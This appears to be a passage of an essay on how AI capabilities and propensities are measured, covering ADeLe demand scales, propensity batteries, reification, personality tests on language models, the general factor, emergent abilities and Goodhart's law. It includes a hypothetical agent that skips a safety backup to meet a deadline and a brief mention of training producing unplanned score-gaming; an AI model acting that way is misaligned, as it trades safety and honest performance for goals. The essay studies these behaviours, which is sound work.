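A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. Philosophers call this kind of property a *disposition*. Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as two families of dispositions. A capability shows in how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a sum, and a propensity shows in how it varies with incentives, such as whether anyone seems to be watching. The researchers write both as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given the conditions π and the system's own properties θ.

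Measuring a disposition then has three requirements:

1. Hypothesise which conditions cause the behaviour to vary.
2. Measure those conditions independently of how the system behaves.
3. Vary the conditions and map how the probability of the behaviour changes.

The evaluator also has to say which system the result describes. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, but the glass and box together may not be. Similarly, a model can have a disposition that never shows in a chatbot built on it, because the chatbot adds filters and standing instructions.

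Suppose an agent can skip a safety backup to meet a deadline, and an evaluator thinks the stated cost of missing the deadline affects the agent's choice. The evaluator knows that cost in pounds before running any model. The evaluator writes scenarios that differ only in the amount and runs two models many times on each. The results in this example are invented.

| Stated cost of missing the deadline | Model A skips the backup | Model B skips the backup |
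|---|---|---|
| £100 | 1% | 26% |
| £1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| £10,000 | 27% | 26% |
| £100,000 | 73% | 26% |

Models A and B both take the risk in about 26 per cent of runs overall. A test with only the two cheapest scenarios would put A's rate at 3 per cent, and one with only the two most expensive would put it at 50 per cent, while B's rate would stay at 26 per cent in either test. A's results follow a logistic curve that rises by 2 logits with each tenfold increase in cost and crosses 50 per cent at about £32,000. Like the force at which a glass breaks, this threshold is measured in a unit that exists independently of the test.

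If the curve continues, A would skip the backup 95 per cent of the time at £1 million. Voudouris and colleagues want to use this kind of extrapolation for behaviour that is too dangerous to test, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without testing it until it fails. They admit that the main difficulty is finding conditions that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

### What averages and fitted difficulties leave out

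Voudouris and colleagues say that benchmark averages and item response models "bypass these steps entirely". They compare scoring 62.5 per cent on a maths benchmark to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some glass tubes of unknown liquids. If five of the eight respond, the tea has a temperature of 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea gets a higher number, but the number also depends on the choice of indicators.

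Item response models usually calculate a question's difficulty from which systems got it wrong. Two questions can therefore have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and test designers can't work out from the number how to write another equally hard question. A system's score can also change when researchers add or remove other systems from the analysis, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

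These criticisms apply to models fitted without a theory of what makes questions hard. Voudouris and colleagues note that the 1973 linear logistic test model avoids some of these criticisms. In that model, difficulty is a weighted sum of features such as the number of steps, and the data determine only the weights. METR's time horizon also comes closer to the three requirements than Voudouris and colleagues' general claim suggests, since METR times people on most tasks and then relates models' success to those times. The argument also omits an advantage of the Rasch model, which is that the results can show whether the steps on its scale are equal.

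Their example of a propensity shows how hard the first requirement is to meet. They introduce it as honesty under pressure, but they propose to count instances of disallowed advice, which a perfectly honest model might give.

### Levels written in advance

Few conditions can be measured in units like pounds or hours. To measure the others, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote descriptions of how much a task demands. They call their method ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

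ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and its rubric describes every level with three examples. A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75 per cent.

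Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known psychology puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* (2026), a reanalysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives two examples for spatial reasoning. Predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complicated machine is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales follow the stages of education, from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

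Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The annotations alone showed that many benchmarks don't test what their developers intended. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

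### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the level of demand. Most questions make several demands at once, so at each level they keep only the questions in which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. For knowledge of the natural sciences, that left 3,785 questions. They then fit a logistic curve, called the *characteristic curve*, and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3.

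The model answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or its ability of 4.3. The ability value also doesn't depend on other models, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

An ability profile lists a model's values on all 18 scales. With just four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is below the demand. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models did better on logic, quantities and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

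The ability value depends more on the questions than the example with copies suggests. As the Policy Lab's post points out, a question at level 5 for logic and level 2 for everything else counts the same on the logic scale as one at level 5 for everything, although the second is surely harder. Replacing the first kind of question with the second would therefore lower a model's measured logic. A weakness in one ability can also affect the scales for others. If a model knows a lot of mathematics but little physics, and it fails a question at level 4 for mathematics and level 3 for physics, the failure counts against its mathematics and doesn't count on the physics scale.

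The battery has no questions above level 5, and the best models still answer more than half of the questions at that level correctly. To make every curve come down eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. An ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on where they put that point.

The method meets the first two of Voudouris and colleagues' requirements better than the third. Zhou and colleagues sorted existing questions by level instead of writing sets that differ in only one demand, and several demands tend to rise together. For example, the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other scales, so a falling curve on one scale may partly reflect demands measured by another.

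### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the levels help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, they trained a random forest (a program that combines the votes of many decision trees) on each question's 19 numbers. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text, and with a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The table gives each predictor's average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

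| Questions to predict | 19 demand numbers | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the levels worked as well as the fine-tuned model. For each model being predicted, training took four seconds with the levels and 300 hours with the fine-tuned model. On new benchmarks, the levels did clearly better, while the embeddings were no better than guessing. The probabilities predicted from the levels on these benchmarks differed from the actual success rates by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

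A score of 0.75 still leaves many questions wrongly ranked, and OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, was harder to predict, at 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models.

### Too little and too much

More ability rarely makes a model worse at a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An assistant that never answers without complete certainty is of little use, and one that answers everything will make things up. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore give each question an interval, from a lower bound l to an upper bound u, in which a model's propensity θ should lie. They multiply two logistic curves:

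P(success) = N · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The first curve lowers the chance of success when the propensity is too weak, and the second lowers it when the propensity is too strong. If r is half the width of the interval, the other two quantities are

a = a₀ + e^(1/r) − 1 and N = 1/σ(ar)²,

where a₀ sets the basic steepness. N makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the interval, and the adjustment to a keeps it near 50 per cent at both bounds. If there is no upper bound, the second curve and N both equal 1, which leaves the one-sided logistic model used for abilities.

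Their example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so they count the second as correct. On a scale of risk aversion, they put the interval at −3 to 1. With a₀ = 1, the formula gives:

| Risk aversion θ | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct choice | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

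"Correct" here means the choice with the highest average payout, but someone who needs $10 for the bus home would sensibly take a certain $10 over a gamble that pays more on average. The scale therefore measures departures from a standard the evaluator chose, and anyone who reports that a model is "too cautious" should say which standard they used.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. For each, they made about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned the intervals using rubrics that run from −3 to +3. The researchers then gave twelve models standing instructions to show each propensity at one of seven strengths and estimated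 θ from the answers.

The estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.90 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only 4 of 12 for introversion. Without such instructions, GPT-4o scored −1.34 for risk aversion and Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, so both tended to seek risk. One estimate for o1 was −13.68, with an error of 393, on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3. The answers behind it evidently contained almost no information about the model's position on the scale.

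This shows that the scales respond to blatant instructions, which is a minimum requirement. In a more demanding test, of prediction, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied. They trained random forests on the 18 ADeLe levels with and without annotations for ultracrepidarianism. The annotations raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69, with gains of 0.016 to 0.019 depending on the models' instructions. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding three propensities made almost no difference when the predictor had been trained on questions from the same benchmarks (a gain of 0.0015). On benchmarks left out of training, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

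These gains are small but fairly consistent. The random forests received each question's annotations, not each model's measured propensity, so the gains show that the annotations contain information about which questions a model will get wrong. They don't show that a model with a measured θ of +2 will behave as the formula predicts. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others.

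### A battery of 28 propensities

Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026). They arranged these in five groups, from those they consider closest to an agent's core, such as risk aversion, through needs, personality traits and social influence, to values such as tradition and security. The battery doesn't include sycophancy, but it does include agreeableness and conformity, which overlap with it. Many of the propensities' names come from personality questionnaires, but the battery scores a model's choices in described situations instead of its statements about itself.

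Each of the 8,376 questions has a correct option, an option that only a biased agent would choose, and an option that is wrong for some other reason. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended interval. GPT-5.1 then assigned each question an interval from the rubric without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and both bounds were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Exact agreement ranged from 62 per cent for cooperativeness to 6 per cent for psychopathy.

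One level is a large error on a seven-level scale. GPT-5.1 also tended to lengthen intervals meant to stop at 0 and shorten the longest ones. The average length barely changed, but the intervals were more alike in length than GPT-4o's intended ones. Romero and colleagues say they have checked only internal consistency, because nobody knows the right intervals. They have not yet used the battery to measure any model. They expect researchers to judge the rubrics by how well they explain and predict behaviour.

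### Is a level a unit?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as absolute and say their ability values lie on a ratio scale. A follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), gives the fullest defence of this. It states that the levels have an absolute zero and consistent differences, and that the rubrics were designed so that "doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success".

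The zero is reasonable, since copying a text needs no spatial reasoning. But the rule about log-odds can't be right as it stands. If a model's log-odds of success were 2 at level 1, they would be 1 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 4. They would never reach zero, so the model would never fall to the 50 per cent success rate that defines its ability. The rule makes sense if it is about *odds*. A model with an ability of 4 would then have odds of 4 to 1 at level 1, 2 to 1 at level 2 and even odds at level 4, as in Bradley and Terry's formula. But Zhou and colleagues fit a different curve, in which each extra level subtracts the same amount of log-odds.

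Volume, the scale for how long a task takes, has the clearest steps. Except at the lowest levels, tasks at each level take ten times as long as those at the level before, and level 5 starts at 16 hours of work for a competent person. Volume is an interval scale because equal steps are equal ratios of time, but level 4 isn't meaningfully twice level 2, since the zero of a logarithmic scale depends on whether time is counted in seconds or minutes.

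The other scales are not based on such a quantity. Nobody has shown that the step from primary to middle school knowledge equals the step from undergraduate to graduate knowledge. The Policy Lab reports that the best models' abilities have risen in a nearly straight line over time on almost every scale. On Volume, this means task length has grown exponentially, which agrees with METR's trend. The Policy Lab acknowledges that a straight line is harder to interpret on the other scales.

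The steps on the propensity scales look even less equal. In Romero and colleagues' rubric for cooperativeness, an agent at −1 might lose a $500 fee to avoid working with others, one at −2 might let its company go bankrupt, and one at −3 might let a whole section of the power grid be destroyed. These levels rank how much it takes to overcome a bias, as in the backup example, but without an amount like the £32,000.

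Accurate predictions don't show that the steps between levels are equal. A random forest splits questions at thresholds, such as "level 3 or above", so it would make practically the same predictions if the levels were numbered 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 400. The AUROC scores therefore support the order of the levels but not their spacing. One way to test the spacing is to fit a logistic model in which each level has its own effect on the log-odds, and check whether the effects are equally spaced for many different models.

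People also chose what the scales measure. Zhou and colleagues adapted most of the abilities from a list that earlier researchers drew from work on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture. Five people tested the rubrics and agreed fairly well. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of the dispositional argument, ADeLe, the two-sided model and the battery, so these four works are not independent endorsements of the approach.

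GPT-4o's levels agreed with the five people's consensus at 0.86 on average. The preprint calls this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because an annotator that rated every question exactly one level too high would still have a perfect rank correlation. It would also raise every model's measured ability by about one level, so the models would keep their order but the descriptions attached to their levels would be wrong.

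GPT-4o, the annotator, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict in all three comparisons. This may be because it has the same blind spots when annotating as when being tested, though Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable. The supplement includes tests with two other annotating models and with deliberately altered levels. These tests can show how much the results depend on GPT-4o, but they can't reveal mistakes that all the annotators share. Ability values from different annotators are best treated as separate scales until someone compares them.

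The follow-up paper accepts that ADeLe's levels are not calibrated within or across scales, and proposes to define them by the share of the world's population that could answer a question. If that share is p, the question's level would be −log p, to some fixed base. With base 10, one person in ten could answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred at level 2. Every step would then have the same definition on every scale. But a language model has to estimate the shares by adjusting results from particular groups, such as school pupils, and the Policy Lab considers the extrapolation to all of humanity too fragile to use for now. Voudouris and colleagues also want scales that continue beyond human ability, whereas in base 10 a question that only one living person could answer would be at about level 9.9, and one that nobody could answer would have no finite level.

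## How a summary number comes to be treated as a real property

*Reification* means treating a number that summarises behaviour as a real property that causes that behaviour. For example, a model's ability of 4.3 on one of ADeLe's scales is a point on a curve that researchers fitted to the model's answers, so it summarises the answers and doesn't explain them. Someone who says the model gets questions right because it has that much ability is reifying the score. This is rarely deliberate and usually comes from an ordinary mistake about what a test, a correlation or a graph can show.

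### Personality tests designed for people

A personality questionnaire gives a number for anything that can fill it in. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the arm had died. Psychologists choose the questions by studying how people answer them, and check that the scores predict what people do. We learn nothing about language models from that work, so Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score as an amount of the human trait.

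A model can produce some of the evidence for a human-like personality just by giving the same answer to every item on a test. On one widely used five-point test, people's average scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the midpoint of 3. Such tests usually include reversed items, which the tester scores backwards, so an answer of 4 counts as 2. A test of neuroticism might combine "I worry about things" with the reversed item "I keep my cool". If there are equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3, which is within the range of human averages.

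Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of models' apparent personality comes from answering in this way. They gave 56 chat models (46 open and 10 proprietary) 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, they had existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk. They assumed that each answer x follows

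x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait. The *response bias* b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question, and k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. If F is a respondent's average raw answer to the ordinary items and R the average for the reversed ones, the estimates are

θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

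| Respondent | F | R | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

On a test without reversed items, both would score 4 and seem equally anxious.

People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". For neuroticism, agreement with these two kinds of statement had a correlation of −0.82 across people. Across models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, which is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five personality traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the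 models' range to about 78 to 87 per cent.

More capable models had less bias, but the effect of size was weak and could be due to chance. The proprietary models did better. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

Bias also made poor tests look reliable. Psychologists often use an index called Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, to check whether answers to a test's items are consistent with one another. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models scored 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good evidence of a single trait. On tests with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, their consistency fell to about zero. Across the 29 tests, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people.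 A tester could therefore change a model's profile by choosing different items. Every model's profile shifted more between ordinary and reversed items than the average person's did. That comparison is a little unfair, since averaging over many people cancels out biases in opposite directions.

A large share of bias doesn't prove that models have no traits, since models that training had made equally agreeable would also differ only in bias. But those models would cluster at the agreeable end of the scale, and the models in the study clustered near the midpoint, as we'd expect if the content of the items had little effect on their answers. The study is strong evidence against comparing these open models by their personality scores, but weaker evidence about the best proprietary models, since it covered only ten. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that models lack dispositions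 altogether, because items like "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong questions. The bias isn't just sycophancy either, since some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) had earlier found a similar problem with a different method. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs through the Lens of Latent Variables*, they gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. If a questionnaire measures six traits, answers to items about the same trait should vary together. This mostly held for the human answers, but the items grouped largely arbitrarily in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. For both models, the first group consisted almost entirely of reversed items, which is what response bias would produce.

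People who scored higher on "sadistic cruelty" tended to score lower on honesty and humility (a correlation of −0.33), but GPT-3.5's scores for the two rose together (0.40). This suggests that the questionnaire may not measure the same traits in GPT-3.5 as in people. A reader who saw only the average scores could have mistaken them for evidence of a safety problem, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on cruelty. GPT-4 showed the expected negative correlation, which a less careful researcher could have taken as proof that the questionnaire works on it.

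This design's weak point is that it treats repeated answers from one model like answers from different people. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every item about cruelty in all 401 runs. Answers that never vary leave nothing to analyse, even though a model with a completely stable disposition would give exactly those answers. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model is more like a person or a population.

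Sühr and colleagues extend their objection to exams, where it is less convincing, because a model that answers bar exam questions correctly does have that ability. The mistake is to infer that a model that passes the exam is a competent lawyer. People who pass rarely invent court cases, but the same may not be true of models. A judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that AI had generated.

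### A factor taken for a cause

The best-known dispute about reification concerns human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains this. His work led to *factor analysis*, a method for finding a small number of underlying variables (factors) that would account for the correlations between tests. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of treating this mathematical summary as a thing inside the head.

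A large share for one factor is less impressive than it sounds. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the best single weighted sum of the scores accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five tests that correlate at 0.5 give 60 per cent. The 60 per cent restates the correlations without saying where they came from.

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the pattern of correlations Spearman attributed to a general factor could arise without one. He invented ten tests and 145 dice, and a boy's score on each test was the total of that test's dice. Of these, 109 dice counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five. No die counted towards all ten, so there was no general ability in the scores. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share s of them,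 their scores correlate at s/√(n₁n₂), so two tests with 20 and 21 dice and five in common correlate at 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 throws in total, and the scores passed the test that Spearman used to prove a general factor.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to this. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, got a similar result with random overlaps. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities each. Eleven tests drew at random from a shared pool of 500 abilities, and each also used some abilities of its own. One factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in scores, and by a standard statistical check, no second factor was needed. Over 1,000 repeats with new random draws, one factor accounted for 29 per cent of the variation on average.

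A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose test i draws s_i abilities from a pool of N and uses t_i abilities in total. Two tests i and j will then share about s_i·s_j/N abilities, so their expected correlation is

r = (s_i·s_j/N) / √(t_i·t_j) = [s_i/√(N·t_i)] × [s_j/√(N·t_j)].

The expected correlation between two tests is the product of one number for each test, which is exactly the pattern that a single general ability would produce. Shalizi's first test used 506 abilities, 478 of them from the pool, and his second used 388, 326 of them from the pool. The numbers for these tests are 0.95 and 0.74, so they should correlate at about 0.70.

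Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. He argues that if any ability in the pool can contribute to any test, then each is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson's later theory only restates Spearman's. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the simulation disproves *g*, and Thomson also warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction. But the reply doesn't work against the 1916 dice, because none of them counted towards more than half the tests.

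The two theories also predict different effects from improving an ability. Improving one ability in Shalizi's pool would slightly raise scores on the tests that use it, while improving a single general ability would raise scores on every test. Correlations between scores can't show which would happen, so someone has to improve an ability and measure the scores again.

### One factor across benchmarks

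Language models produce a stronger general factor than people do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because their tests covered a narrower range than full human intelligence tests do. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a factor that accounted for 90 per cent of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks.

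Such figures are high partly because developers build each model to beat the last, so later models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from every score, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A single underlying mechanism could explain the remainder, but so could overlapping training data or differences in size between models released in the same month. The Epoch Capabilities Index can therefore predict benchmark scores well even if no single capability causes them.

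Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. The last group contains only four models, so the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Later models also score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, and this bunching lowers correlations even if nothing else has changed. Over all the models together, the factor's share on these benchmarks fell only slightly, from a peak of 95.5 per cent to 93.3. Krakauer admits that there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

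Another of his findings is mostly a result of arithmetic. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes some of this as evidence of real trade-offs between skills. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. If one is above zero, the others have to be below it on average. For five such remainders with equal variance, the average correlation has to be −1/4, almost exactly what he found. Individual pairs may still be informative. For example, the remainders for competition maths and graduate-level science had a correlation of +0.59, though from only 19 models.

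Unlike Spearman and Thomson, AI evaluators can train a copy of a model on legal questions and check whether it also gets better at chemistry. If only the law score rises, the training didn't increase a quantity that both scores depend on, however closely the scores correlate across models.

### A threshold taken for a jump

A graph can also suggest a property that isn't there. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which small models lack, larger ones have, and nobody could predict by extending the trend from the small ones. On a graph of accuracy against model size, the line stays near zero and then climbs steeply, so it looks as if models suddenly acquire the ability at a certain size.

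*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric often creates the sharp rise in scores. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Whole answer right |
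|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds an average of three correct tokens to a ten-token answer, but only 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds half as many correct tokens and 49 points. A small test would usually give the model at 0.50 a score of zero, so the early progress wouldn't show up.

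Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger, but with partial credit for nearly correct answers, it improved smoothly. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench tasks appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. In image-recognition networks, they produced "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh enough metric.

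Wei replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. This is a good defence of the metric. A bank transfer is useless if only nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct, so a model can go from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. But the point about the cause still stands, because a jump in usefulness doesn't require a jump in anything inside the model.

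Later results complicated both positions. In 2024 Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several benchmarks, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and on multiple-choice tests this threshold remained even with smooth metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every case. In the same year Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave models equal practice on the test's type of task, and apparent jumps gradually disappeared as the practice increased. Some jumps may therefore show when models learn how a test works, such as how to match an option to its letter, rather than when they learn its subject matter.

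Schaeffer and a larger group also found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when the probability of the right answer rises steadily. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to the few wrong options listed, which can rise or fall. Anyone who reports a sudden new ability should therefore show that it also appears under partial-credit scoring and after practice on the format. Someone who only wants to know when a model will become usable for a job can measure success at that job instead.

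### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists use the term *jingle fallacy* for assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name, and *jangle fallacy* for assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ.

The three sycophancy tests on which fine-tuning moved the same models in opposite directions are a clear case for the first, and "intelligence" is another. Sühr and colleagues report that the developers of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, set out to measure knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. The developers of MMLU-Pro, a later version, wrote that MMLU and two benchmarks of reasoning and science questions measured "general intelligence", which the original developers had never claimed. MMLU has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so a ten-point gain in law raises its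 plain average nearly six times as much as a ten-point gain in chemistry. There may be good reasons for this weighting, but nobody has argued that performance in law is a nearly six times better sign of intelligence than performance in chemistry.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. It concludes that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. If so, a developer who reports gains on six of them is reporting roughly the same improvement each time.

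Treating correlated benchmarks as separate evidence risks counting the same evidence twice, but their correlation doesn't show that they measure one construct. Among children aged two to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate across models because of a shared cause, so a researcher would need an experiment like the one with legal questions to show that both measure the same construct.

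Developers make the problem worse when they justify a new benchmark's name by its correlation with older benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called "IntelliBench", whose developers argue that it measures intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the older benchmarks really track the amount of computing power used in pretraining, the correlation shows that IntelliBench does too. Even if researchers defined machine intelligence as pretraining compute, readers would still understand "intelligence" in its human sense.

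### A number that becomes a target

People who believe that a score is a property assume that raising the score raises the property. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The popular version, *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of real ability and test-specific skill, such as familiarity with the question format, and that the two are independent. At first, models differ in ability with a standard deviation of 10 points and in test-specific skill with one of 3. The correlation between score and ability is then

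10 / √(10² + 3²) = 0.96.

Suppose the benchmark then becomes famous, and some developers train hard for it while others don't. The standard deviation of test-specific skill is now 15, and the correlation falls to 10/√(10² + 15²), or 0.55, even though nobody has cheated and the questions are the same. If every developer had gained the same amount from practice, the correlation would have stayed at 0.96 and the scores would only have become too high. Uneven preparation is therefore worse for rankings than heavy preparation by everyone, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could make models more comparable by giving them all the same practice.

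In "Escaping AI's Measurement Trap" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply this to government oversight, which relies largely on benchmarks and safety tests. They argue that the tests come from the same competitive industry as the models, so regulators can't treat them as an outside check. They compare the result to schools that teach to the test and programmers who write needlessly long code because their employer counts lines. They want oversight to rely more on "learning and inquiry" and less on scores.

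An ordinary evaluation doesn't change a model's parameters, so Gasser and colleagues are partly wrong to write that AI models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on, without a human designing the adaptation. The adaptation happens between versions, when developers choose training data and rewards, so people and companies can still decide how much to train for a test. The claim is more accurate for reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble the benchmark, where training does produce unplanned ways to raise the score.

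Their practical conclusion is stronger than this argument for it. A regulator who approves any model with a score above some line gives every developer a reason to raise the score without making the model safer. But companies can also prepare for interviews and inspections, and outsiders find those results harder to compare than two scores on the same test. It seems better to use a score to decide where to look more closely than to make it the sole condition for approval.

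### Useful without being real

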